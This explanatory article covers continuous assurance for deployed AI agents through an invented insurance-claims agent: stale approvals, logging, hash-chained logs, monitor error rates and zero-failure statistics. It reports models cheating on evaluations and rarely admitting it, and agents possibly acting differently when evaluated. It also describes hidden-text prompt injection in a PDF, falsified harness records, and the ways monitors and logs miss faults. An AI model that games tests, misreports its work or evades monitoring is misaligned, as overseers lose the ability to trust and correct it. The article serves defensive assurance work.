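# Continuous monitoring and incident records as ongoing assurance for deployed AI agents

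## What is a current assurance status, and why does a one-time approval go out of date?

An AI agent is a system that is built on an AI model and takes actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text for a person to read, an agent can also send a payment order or delete a file. Most agents today run on a large language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, lists external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow as the other usual parts.

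Organisations tend to approve an agent the way they approve other software, with testing and a senior person's signature before deployment. That approval covers the agent as it was tested. A week later the agent may run on a new model, or read a kind of document that nobody tested it on, and the approval on file will not reflect the change. An assurance status is the current verdict on whether the evidence supports the claims on which the agent's permissions depend, and it can change for better or worse on any day.

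### A claims agent and three firms

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that handles motor insurance claims. Garages send in repair estimates, and the agent reads each one, compares it with the customer's policy and orders a payment through the insurer's bank. Suppose also that it orders 5,000 payments a day, averaging $400 each, so $2 million leaves the insurer's account daily.

The software firm is the supplier, and the insurer that runs the agent is the operator. The bank is a relying organisation, because the agent acts on its systems but the bank neither built the agent nor runs it. The bank also knows less about the agent than the other two do. The cyber agencies divide their advice among developers, vendors and operators, and "supplier" here covers both developers and vendors. The example probably goes against the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive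 tasks, but it is useful here because the errors are easy to count.

Before the insurer let the agent pay anyone, the supplier claimed that the agent would make fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000. This is an assurance claim, a specific statement that somebody can test. The agent makes 100,000 payments in 20 days. Evidence is anything that helps show whether the claim is true or false, such as test results, payment logs and complaints from garages. A permission is something the agent is currently allowed to do, such as order payments of up to $2,000 without a person's approval.

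If the error rate rose to one in 1,000, a hundred times the rate in the claim, the insurer would make five wrong payments a day, worth about $2,000. That is a tenth of a percent of the daily total, so an accountant who looked only at totals would miss it.

### Monitoring, assurance and authorisation

Monitoring means gathering measurements and logs while the agent is in use. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for everything from incident monitoring to field studies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the gaps, barriers and open questions.

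Assurance needs a claim as well as data. One definition in NIST's glossary, taken from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1, is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". According to its notes, assurance is relative to specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence. To have assurance that the claims agent "is safe", somebody must first define what safe means for an agent that pays garages, which could start with "fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000".

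Authorisation is permission to act, and NIST defines it in two senses. One is a right that a user, program or process has to a resource, such as the agent's right to place orders in the bank's payment system. The other is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to explicitly accept the risk, such as the decision the insurer's director signed.

Any one of these can exist without the others. The insurer can log every payment and still have no assurance if nobody has compared the logs with a claim about the agent. The bank's software can accept an order because the agent's credentials are valid, even when no current evidence supports letting the agent make payments. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, argues that monitoring needs explicit conditions under which old evidence expires. Without them, monitoring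 can show a change but cannot establish when the earlier validation has lapsed.

### How an approval goes out of date

The cyber agencies' guidance contains an invented case much like the insurer's. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Elsewhere in the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can keep relying on a stale "allow" decision.

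This can happen for at least four reasons, including a break-in, and some of them leave no entry in any change log.

An approval goes out of date most obviously when the agent changes. The supplier may move the claims agent to a newer model that does better on nearly every benchmark, but the tests behind the assurance claim will still describe the old model. A rewritten prompt or a new tool for looking up the price of spare parts raises the same doubt on a smaller scale. Memory is awkward because it can change the agent's behaviour without a new release. If the agent keeps notes on which garages overcharge, then after three months those notes affect what it pays. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes tying permissions to evidence and also considers agents that rewrite their own prompts, skills and memory as they run. Shajari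 argues that nobody should presume a permission survives such a change merely because the agent keeps its name and credentials. This is an argument about design, and the proposal's own tests cover only one simulated trading setup.

The agent's surroundings can also change while the agent stays the same. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose evaluators assumed certain levels of volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions without changing the model, strategy or credentials. For the claims agent, a hailstorm might triple the number of estimates overnight, many of them from garages the agent has never dealt with, for a type of damage that barely featured in the tests. None of this proves that the agent has begun to make mistakes. The old test results are still valid, in the sense of authentic and unexpired, but they may no longer apply to the agent's current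 work.

Agents are poor at noticing such changes. *BlindToChange* (2026) found that they rely on outdated assumptions when the wording of a request doesn't indicate which facts need checking. A windscreen estimate, for example, doesn't show that the insurer changed its agreed prices last month. Higher reasoning effort helped because the models then searched for the update, but an agent that verified everything would be expensive to run.

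Approvals go out of date much faster in some environments than in others. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studied software that adjusts itself while running and needs approval before each adjustment. After the same delay, the share of verdicts that had changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across five test environments. A fixed rule such as "approvals last a month" would therefore be far too strict in some settings and far too lax in others.

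An approval can go out of date when people discover a new attack, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a security researcher shows that white text in a PDF estimate can make this type of agent raise the amount it pays. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. (The cyber agencies' example is a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.) The claims agent already had this weakness when it was approved. Its test report is still accurate, but the testers never tried this attack, and criminals now will. The agencies concede that existing catalogues of threats may not fully capture attacks unique to agents, so more such discoveries seem likely.

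Finally, the agent's behaviour can shift with no recorded change. On Tuesday it starts to pay estimates that it would have queried on Monday, yet the insurer's change log is empty. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe agents that degrade silently, without any modification by their users, because of updated model weights, stale search indexes, altered software interfaces or expired permissions. Someone made most of those changes, but the firm running the agent has no record of them. Levy and Berger's concern began in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where a home-made agent had started to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would detect that it had stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one could answer.

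Levy and Berger argue that silent degradation happens but do not measure how often. Measuring it would be hard because, as the cyber agencies point out, an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, through randomness in the model or small differences in context. One odd payment therefore does not establish that the agent's behaviour has shifted. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. If the claims agent did that, the insurer based its approval on behaviour that the agent did not show in use.

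Logging model updates matters to the insurer because a logged update can automatically trigger a new check, while an unlogged one shows up only in measurements of what the agent does, if at all.

There is little research on these questions. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 deal mainly with how well agents behave and 14 with whether the evidence stays valid over time. Two thirds of the papers study agents in simulated environments, and about a fifth in real ones. Mirto and colleagues call the general problem evidence decay, and stress that a claim can go out of date without the system ever failing a release-time test. The paperwork may then look compliant long after the evidence behind it has stopped being valid.

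### Five values for the status

A plain yes or no would lump together a proven fault, an overdue review and a broken network connection. Five values keep them apart.

| Status | Meaning | The claims agent, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The evidence supports all the claims | Tests and payment reviews match the version now running and the estimates now arriving |
| Weakened | Some of the support has gone | After the hailstorm, the tests cover only part of the work |
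| Suspended | The responsible party has withdrawn its assurance pending review | The supplier is investigating the hidden-text attack |
| Expired | The evidence is too old | The last payment review is past its time limit, though nobody has found a fault |
| Unknown | Whoever asks cannot obtain the status | The bank sends a query and gets no answer |

These are working names for the sections that follow, and published schemes use others. According to Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem*, agentic AI has no universally adopted assurance method, and the terms are not settled either. Shajari gives "supported", "degraded" and "unassured" as possible labels for a single claim. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor, a customised chatbot, that answers "not ready" when it can confirm a failure and "unknown" when it cannot verify something, such as whether a source document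 is up to date. It reached the expected verdict in all six scenarios. Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected verdicts, so the result shows that the distinction is workable but is little evidence of how many real failures the auditor would catch.

A status of "expired" or "unknown" is not a finding against the agent. "Unknown" also depends on who is checking. If the bank's connection is down, it can't establish the agent's status, even though the insurer may have it as "current" at the same time.

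Shajari treats the status labels as assessments and leaves it to a separate policy to decide what the agent is permitted to do. Two banks could receive the status "weakened" for the same agent, and one might refuse its larger payments while the other continued to accept them.

### From observation to action

A working arrangement has six links: observation, claim, status, delivery to other organisations, permission and action. Suppose that on Thursday a clerk at the insurer rechecks the past week's payments and finds four that the agent should have refused. This observation means the claim is no longer supported, because four errors in about 35,000 payments is far more than expected at a rate of one in 100,000. The insurer then changes the status from current to weakened.

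The bank cannot see the insurer's logs, so it must receive the new status in a form it can check. Shajari's proposal has a similar sequence, from evidence to claims, then to policy, and then to what the agent may do. Here, delivery is a separate step because three firms are involved and the bank, which executes the payments, does not hold the evidence. Once the bank has the status, it narrows the agent's permission so that any order above $500 now needs a person's approval.

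An order for $900 that the agent placed at 9 a.m. may still be in the bank's queue at 2 p.m., after the agent's permission has shrunk. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) call this the evaluation–execution gap in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*. An approval that was valid when issued may no longer authorise the action once the facts, evidence, policy or authority behind it have changed. They propose checking the order again at the moment of dispatch, which works only for actions that pass through the checking layer.

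## What can monitoring data show about an agent in use?

Observation comes first in that arrangement, and monitoring data supplies most of it. The insurer could record hundreds of things about its claims agent, but many would have no bearing on whether it makes fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000. It helps to start with the claim about the agent and then identify the records needed to test it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable when somebody has fixed four things before looking at any data: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records that would settle the claim (and who writes them), and the rule for deciding.

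### What each kind of data can settle

A tool call is the agent's request to another piece of software, and its arguments are the values the agent fills in, such as the amount and the garage's account number. A log of calls with their arguments can support a claim like "the agent never ordered more than $2,000 without a person's approval". A log without arguments could not support that claim, because it would show 5,000 payment orders but none of the amounts. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity cover the action but not arguments such as the recipient. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each event: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent read, the code versions and, where one agent works for another,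 who delegated the task. A log with all eight fields would still not show that a garage's estimate was honest.

Permission refusals provide narrower evidence. If the bank's software rejects the agent's $2,600 order, the refusal shows that the agent tried to exceed its limit and that the limit held that time. A jump from two refusals a week to forty is a good reason to check whether something has changed. A week with no refusals is harder to interpret, since the agent may have stayed within its limits or its orders may have bypassed the check. Refusals also provide almost no evidence about the claim on wrong payments, because most wrong payments would be for permitted amounts.

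The bank's own ledger shows which account received how much money and when. It can support the claim that every order led to exactly one payment, to the account the agent named. It does not show whether the garage did the work. That may emerge weeks later, when a customer complains or an assessor inspects the car. Rao and colleagues found that the correct answers needed to check deployed systems often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

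Configuration and version records list the model, prompt, tools and limits in force. They can support the claim that the agent in use is the one the insurer tested, provided they cover tool definitions and approval settings as well as the model. They omit any update that nobody logged, and because they show only what the agent could do, establishing what it did requires a record of the run. The Australian Government requires agencies to monitor agents continuously under its standard for agentic AI, and suggests also watching for changes in an agent's authorisations and environment.

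Human review of a random sample gives the most direct evidence of whether payments were wrong. A clerk compares each sampled payment with the estimate, the photographs and the policy. But errors are rare. If the clerk reviews 200 payments a day and the true error rate is one in 100,000, they will find a wrong payment about once every 500 days. At one in 1,000, they would find one about every five days, so sampling can reveal a large rise in errors fairly soon. The next section covers how much a long run of clean reviews proves statistically.

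Reviewers may also be less independent than they seem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, which argues that people tend to accept an agent's stated intent when they review its code alongside its explanation. The insurer's clerk should therefore probably read the estimate before the agent's reason for paying it.

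Finally, the insurer can keep testing the live system by sending the agent an invented estimate with a known right answer, such as a bill for damage that the policy excludes. If the agent's answer changes, and the change persists when the insurer repeats the test, the agent's behaviour has probably shifted. These tests cover only the cases that someone thought to write.

Simulated tests can find faults that ordinary records don't show. In a log of sanctions checks, for example, a missed match looks the same as a customer who isn't on the list. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it worked on customer cases without deciding them. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. A simulated test then exposed the cause, a rule that dropped the accent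 marks from Vietnamese names.

Checking many claims about an agent requires several records. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. Approval must be a grant, which a separate authorisation server issues for that recipient and attachment. For the first email, the logs of the agent, the server and the mail gateway all agree, so the email complied. For the second, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, the gateway's log shows delivery, and the server's complete log contains no grant. This email alone contradicts the firm's claim that it complied all month. For the third, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, and Zhao calls the case "undecidable" because the grant may have existed.

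One well-documented exception can refute a claim, but supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any exception. Zhao proves this under stated assumptions, but the case is a teaching example that did not involve running an agent.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues' study for NIST, published in March 2026, covers the field more broadly. They started with 23 papers and followed citations and suggestions until they had 87. They also held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew more than 250 participants. Reviewers then sorted extracts from the papers and statements from the participants into six categories of monitoring.

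| NIST category | A question it raises about the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still pay the right estimates? |
| Operational | Does it stay available, and how long do garages wait? |
| Human factors | Can clerks understand its decisions? |
| Security | Can a garage manipulate it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow insurance law and the insurer's own rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect customers and garages as a whole? |

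In the functionality category, participants had trouble detecting drift, meaning a gradual change in the agent's inputs or performance. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The insurer needs a baseline from the time of approval, a threshold for how far results may move from it, and some correct answers to measure against, and participants reported problems with all three.

Logs are also split across organizations. The supplier may hold the record of model calls, while the insurer holds the claim files and the bank holds the payment records. Communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every part of the system at the same instant. A model's developer learns how customers use it only if those customers monitor its use and report back, which personal data or confidentiality promises may prevent. Participants also saw few incentives to report incidents.

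The study draws on practitioners' opinions and findings from papers published up to June 2025, so it is a useful list of problems but does not measure how common each one is.

### Who writes the log?

An agent's own account of whether it followed the rules is poor evidence for the insurer, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 runs each. All five cheated, by breaking a stated rule or stepping outside what the task allowed. When AISI asked them afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. The insurer can't count on the agent's written reasoning either, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming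 harder to monitor* (2026) warns that such reasoning is becoming less reliable to monitor.

Most of an agent's log comes from the harness, the ordinary software that passes the model's requests to its tools. This is better than asking the model, but it is still a single record produced by the system under examination. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. It also found gaps that nobody had created deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar problem, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set, and all 19 records looked complete.

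Dai and colleagues' remedy is a ledger kept outside the harness. It logs all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record, flagging events missing from the record as omissions and entries missing from the ledger as inventions or alterations. In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The tasks were short coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not carry over to an agent that runs for weeks.

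The ledger can also reveal when a harness feeds the model false information. Dai and colleagues changed failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the record received them, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false results. The ledger's process log still held the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

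The insurer already has something similar for payments, because the bank keeps its own ledger. If the bank's ledger lists 5,003 payments on a day when the agent's log has only 5,000, someone needs to explain the three extra payments. There may be no second record of the emails the agent sends to garages.

The same reasoning applies to drift. Researchers, developers and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026, and the resulting consensus includes ten principles for managing agents. Under one of them, runtime assurance, an agent in use should continue to satisfy the properties that its evaluators validated. In practice, according to the guidance, drift detection must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. The developer, the platform or an independent party may provide it. This guidance reflects expert agreement on good practice, and the document includes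 no test of how well independent detection works.

### How a chain of hashes exposes a deleted entry

A truthful log is little use if somebody can quietly edit it later. Tamper-evident logs guard against this with a hash, a function that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different string. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking an agent's permissions on a separate machine, gives each row of its log a sequence number, the hash of the previous row and a hash of its own. The software computes a row's own hash from the previous hash, the number and the row's contents. The claims agent's log might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

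| Row | Payment | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 to Garage A | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | $610 to Garage B | 7c1e | b205 |
| 3 | $1,900 to Garage C | b205 | 4f9a |
| 4 | $380 to Garage D | 4f9a | e63d |

Suppose a dishonest employee deletes row 3 to hide the payment to Garage C.

1. The checking program recomputes the hash of row 1 and gets 7c1e, which matches.
2. It does the same for row 2 and gets b205, which also matches.
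3. The next row it finds is row 4. The numbering has skipped, and the row gives its previous hash as 4f9a where the program expects b205. The program reports a break.
4. To hide the break, the employee renumbers row 4 as row 3 and changes its previous hash to b205. Both values feed into the row's own hash, so e63d is now wrong too. The employee must recompute it, and then do the same for every later row.

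An employee with full control of the log can do all that recomputing, and the new chain will pass the check. One defence is to mix a secret key into each hash, so that nobody without the key can produce a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain on logs of ten entries, and the check caught the deletion of a middle entry in all 100 trials. The other defence is to give the latest hash to an outside party such as the bank, because a rewritten chain will end in a different hash.

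The chain alone doesn't show whether someone has deleted rows from the end of the log. If the employee deletes only row 4, rows 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, therefore lets its checker compare the log with a latest hash and a row count stored elsewhere.

A chain does not have to keep customers' details forever, either. In *aiAuthZ*, the row hashes cover a digest of the contents rather than the encrypted contents, so the operator can erase old personal data and the chain will still verify.

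However, a hash chain cannot reveal that a row is missing if the software never wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its record as it ran, leaving out the model's reply on 14 runs and inventing a sentence on another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification on all 28 runs, while the outside ledger exposed every falsification. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not try to guarantee completeness. An insurer that advertises "tamper-proof logs" has therefore answered only half of the bank's question, because those logs may still be incomplete.

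### Monitors make mistakes too

A monitor here is whatever reads the records and flags the ones that look wrong. It is often another language model. Its miss rate is the share of real faults it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions it flags. Dai and colleagues measured both rates for language models and people looking for altered records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of untouched ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of altered records and 42% of untouched ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of untouched ones.

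Suppose the insurer had a monitor for wrong payments with the same rates as Claude Sonnet 5, and suppose the agent's error rate had risen to one in 1,000. Of 5,000 payments in a day, 5 are wrong and 4,995 are right. The monitor flags about 2.5 of the wrong ones and about 250 of the right ones, so only one alarm in 100 is real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

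Here *p* is the fault rate, *d* is the share of faults the monitor catches and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. At the supplier's claimed fault rate of one in 100,000, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Even at the higher error rate, half the alarms would be real only if the monitor flagged no more than about one correct payment in 2,000.

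The number of alarms is also a poor measure of the error rate. In this example, a hundredfold rise in errors raises the daily count from about 250 to 252, while chance alone typically moves it by about 15 in either direction. The insurer can learn about errors from the alarms only after a person has checked them.

Miss rates are harder to measure, because there is no record of the faults that everyone missed. AISI compared its cheating monitor with examples that staff had found by hand, and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passed its first screening for further review. If the insurer did this, its clerks would recheck nearly 240 unflagged payments a day and find a missed error about every eight days, assuming they made no mistakes.

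These rates can go out of date too. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis notes that when a lab switches its coding agent to a new model, the monitor's rules still reflect the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. When the insurer's agent changes models, the monitor should therefore be retested along with the agent.

### What logging and review cost

Making a log tamper-evident takes little time, storage or money. On artificial workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing regular fingerprints of the log to a public blockchain, so that outsiders could check it, cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If each of the insurer's payments produced ten events, the total would be about 26 megabytes and just over a dollar a day. Keeping a second record takes more storage. Dai and colleagues' outside ledger needed at least 1.08 times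 the space of the records it checked, and 2.78 times in the form they stored it.

Monitoring costs more when a firm wants to store and analyze every record. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that a bank would find it impractically expensive to store and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They also report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looks risky.

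Human review time is harder to reduce. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries of its internal coding agents' activity a week. If each of the insurer's 250 daily alarms took five minutes to check, the work would take about 21 hours, or a full day for three clerks, to catch two or three wrong payments worth about $1,000. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

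They advise monitoring most heavily where the risk is greatest. The insurer might have a clerk check every payment above $1,000 and only a sample of the rest. That sample still has to be random and reasonably large, because a wrong payment of $80 counts the same as one of $1,900 under the supplier's claim.

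## How much does a run without failures prove?

Suppose the insurer's clerks check every payment for 30 days and find no errors. This is encouraging, but an agent with an error rate of exactly one in 100,000 payments, which is too high to meet the supplier's claim, would also have a clean month about 22% of the time. The insurer needs to know how long a clean run must be to make luck an implausible explanation.

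### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the chance that any one payment is wrong. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every payment, and that one wrong payment makes the next no more or less likely. The chance that *n* payments in a row are right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

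*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) proves the same bound for AI agents, counting whole episodes of work instead of payments. For the claims agent, at 5,000 payments a day, it works out as follows:

| Clean run | Payments | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5,000 | 60 in 100,000 |
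| 20 days | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 days | 150,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 60 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The insurer needs 300,000 clean payments to establish that the failure rate is below one in 100,000.

The 95% attached to this limit means that an agent with an error rate of one in 100,000 or worse would process 300,000 payments without an error at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent meets the claim also depends on what the insurer had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

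The test also often fails agents that are better than claimed. An agent with half the claimed error rate would fail to go 60 days without an error 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of the claimed rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. To be likely to pass, a supplier needs an agent far better than it promises.

If the clerks find one wrong payment, the claim may still be true, but it takes longer to support. The insurer now looks for the value of *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of one error or none. At that value *np* is about 4.74, so supporting the claim takes about 474,000 payments, or 95 days. With two errors, it takes 126 days. In practice, some errors are more likely than none. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets its bar for deployment at roughly one damaging run in 100,000 and concludes that no current system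 is near it.

### Errors that nobody catches

A clean record means only that no one found an error. If a monitor catches a share *d* of wrong payments, the record limits the rate of caught errors, *dp*, to 3/*n*, so the limit on the overall error rate *p* is 3/(*dn*). With a monitor that catches 40% of errors, the insurer needs 750,000 payments without a confirmed alarm, which takes 150 days.

Random sampling has the same effect. Clerks who review 200 payments a day will take 1,500 days, more than four years, to review 300,000. After a year without finding an error, they could put the error rate below about four in 100,000. A sample this small would take too long to support the supplier's claim, so the insurer needs an automatic check on every payment and a decent estimate of how many errors that check misses. If the check catches 20% of errors rather than 40%, the insurer needs 300 days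 without an alarm instead of 150. If it never catches a certain kind of error, such as payment for repairs that the garage didn't do, even ten years without an alarm would leave the rate of that error unknown.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied safety monitors that can override a self-driving car. Some logs show that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They found that an assessor who relies on such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Similarly, when the insurer's software blocks a payment, somebody must still work out whether the payment would have been wrong.

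### A new model every month

Suppose the supplier changes the model every 30 days and the insurer discards all earlier evidence each time. No version makes more than 150,000 payments, so the upper limit never falls below about two in 100,000, and it gets that low only on the last day before an update. With a monitor that catches 40% of errors, the limit never falls below five in 100,000. Even if the claim were true of every version, the insurer would never have enough evidence to support it.

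More volume and fewer updates would both help. The insurer could also run each new version in shadow mode, on estimates whose right answers it already knows, before letting that version pay anyone. But it would need 300,000 such estimates that resemble the ones now arriving.

### Why extreme claims are out of reach

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Civil aircraft rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and two papers in the early 1990s examined whether anyone could show that software met such a target.

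Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run in testing for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that an observer who begins with no opinion about a program, and watches it run without failure for some period, should expect a 50:50 chance that it will last as long again. By that reasoning, after 60 clean days the insurer has even odds of another 60. Finding and fixing faults tends to improve reliability more slowly as testing continues, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In the paper's data from one command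 and control system, increasing testing nearly 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold.

The supplier's claim is modest by comparison. At 5,000 payments a day, one error in 100,000 is about one every 20 days, which falls in Butler and Finelli's "low reliability" band, so 60 days can be enough to support the claim. A claim of one error in a billion would take more than 1,600 years to support in the same way.

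Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems that don't need extremely reliable software. They cite UK nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For the insurer, one such mechanism could be a payment cap that the bank enforces regardless of what the agent orders.

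### Starting from what is already known

The calculations so far ignore everything the insurer knew before the first payment. Bayesian methods include that knowledge in a prior, a statement of how probable each error rate seems, which the assessor updates as results come in. Few people could honestly state a complete prior, so researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

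*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. With this method, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer would need 69 million miles, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million, more than the standard calculation requires.

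The same reasoning works for the claims agent. Suppose the insurer is 90% confident, before deployment, that the error rate is at most one in 10 million. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a rate just above one in 100,000. The odds in the agent's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. About 75,000 payments without an error would roughly double the odds, because an agent with the worse rate would get that far only 47% of the time. The insurer would need 15 days instead of 60, or 104 days if it started with 10% confidence.

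Most of the reduction in the failure-free operation needed comes from the prior, so it needs a good argument behind it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car could rest on simple safety systems, separate from its machine learning, that engineers can verify by established methods. The insurer might have a similar basis for confidence if ordinary software checked each payment against the policy and a list of agreed prices. A supplier's general confidence in its new language model is much weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that combining several kinds of evidence would raise the provable level of reliability by much.

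With a strong prior, a failure also greatly increases the miles of driving required. For a somewhat stricter safety target, Zhao and colleagues found that one death raised the required distance to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million under the standard method. A nearly perfect car would almost never cause a death, so one death makes the pessimistic possibility far more likely.

### Can evidence carry over to a new version?

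Discarding all the old evidence at each update seems wasteful if the new version is probably at least as good as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new driving a second version would need after the first completed its 69 million miles. The last column applies their formula to a claims agent whose old version completed its 15 clean days.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death | Extra clean days for the claims agent |
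|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 4 |
| 80% | 170 million | About 39 |

At 99% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the insurer could accept monthly updates. At 80%, the new version needs more evidence than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that this seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had a direct reason to believe the old version was very safe, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

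*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who knows the old system's failure rate exactly but has no test results for its replacement. If the assessor is 99% sure that the replacement is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate is about one in 100, because the remaining 1% allows for a system that fails every time. This case is deliberately extreme, and testing the replacement soon lowers the figure. But the insurer still needs strong evidence that the new model is no worse at paying garages before it relies on the old model's record.

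The size of the change matters too. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers can build trust through small improvements, provided the parts interact in simple ways. Correcting an agent's price list might be such an improvement, but replacing its model affects nearly every decision it makes.

Evidence can also carry over when an unchanged system moves to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, with an assessor who is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence added less and less. The argument depends on the new conditions being no harder, so it wouldn't help the insurer after a hailstorm.

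### When payments are not independent

All these figures assume that errors occur independently and at random. That assumption is probably wrong for an AI agent in several ways.

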